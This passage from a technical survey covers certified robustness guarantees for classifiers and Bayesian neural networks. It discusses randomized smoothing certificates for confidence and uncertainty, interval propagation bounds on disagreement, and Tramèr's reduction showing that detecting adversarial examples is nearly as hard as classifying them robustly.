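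Other certificates cover confidence and entropy. *Certifying confidence via randomized smoothing* averages each class's confidence over the noisy copies instead of counting votes, and bounds how far an attack can lower that average. Under the simplest such bound, a perturbation of length $r$ cannot lower an average confidence $s$ below $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s) - r/\sigma\big)$, which is 0.81 for $s = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $r = 0.1$. The paper obtains tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of confidences.

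*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) extends certificates to systems that reject uncertain inputs, using entropy, confidence and the margin between the top two classes as uncertainty scores. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty* bounds the worst calibration an attacker can cause over a set of predictions.

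### Certificates for disagreement

None of these works gives a certified radius for the mutual information or sample variance of a Bayesian neural network, although median smoothing could be used to derive one, since it applies to any score. For a perturbation of length $r$, the median score over noisy copies of the perturbed input stays between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantiles of the scores around the original input. If mutual information over the noisy copies of a clean image has a 16th percentile of 0.02 nats and an 84th percentile of 0.15 nats, no perturbation of length $\sigma$ can move its median outside that range.

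Computing the guarantee would take many forward passes, since every noisy copy needs its own set of posterior samples. With 1,000 copies and 50 samples per copy, one input takes 50,000 passes. The guarantee would also cover only the median score, not the input's own score, so the system would have to use the median for all its decisions.

Interval propagation, an alternative that does not rely on random noise, calculates a lower and an upper limit for each unit in the network. If every input to a unit can move by up to $\epsilon$, a weighted sum can move by at most $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, and passing these limits from layer to layer gives limits on the output. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used this method to bound how confident a network can become near an unfamiliar image. For a Bayesian network, one can apply the method to each posterior sample or let the weights range over intervals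 too. In Wicker's (2025) view, safety-critical uses of Bayesian networks require provable guarantees on the networks' worst-case behaviour.

Certifying low disagreement is easier than certifying high disagreement. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so a certificate that the mean prediction stays confident also limits mutual information and variance. But guaranteeing that successful attacks keep a high score, as a detector requires, takes a lower limit on disagreement. Suppose interval propagation shows that one sample's probability for the first of two classes stays between 0.6 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.2 and 0.3. The probabilities are closest at 0.6 and 0.3, so mutual information is at least 0.046 nats. If the intervals overlap, the probabilities could be equal, and the lower limit is zero. Intervals usually widen from layer to layer, so they will often overlap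 in deep networks.

### Detecting attacks and classifying them correctly

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a strong detector yields a robust classifier. If a system answers clean inputs correctly and, for every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, either answers correctly or rejects the input, then one can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and answers correctly for every perturbation up to $\epsilon/2$.

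To classify an altered input $x'$, the new classifier searches for any input $z$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ that the original system accepts, and returns the system's answer for $z$. The search must succeed, because the clean input $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the system accepts it. Any $z$ the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ by the triangle inequality, and the system accepts it, so the system's answer for $z$ is correct.

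The search could take an impractical amount of computation, so the theorem does not give a usable classifier or rule out good detectors, but it can be used to judge claims about detection. If thresholding mutual information caught every successful attack on CIFAR-10 up to 8/255 while the system still answered 90% of clean images correctly, the same network could be used, given enough computation, to classify 90% of images correctly under any attack up to 4/255. A detection claim that implies far better robust accuracy than the best known classifiers achieve deserves suspicion, and the first thing to check is whether the attacks were designed to evade the detector as well as change the predicted label.
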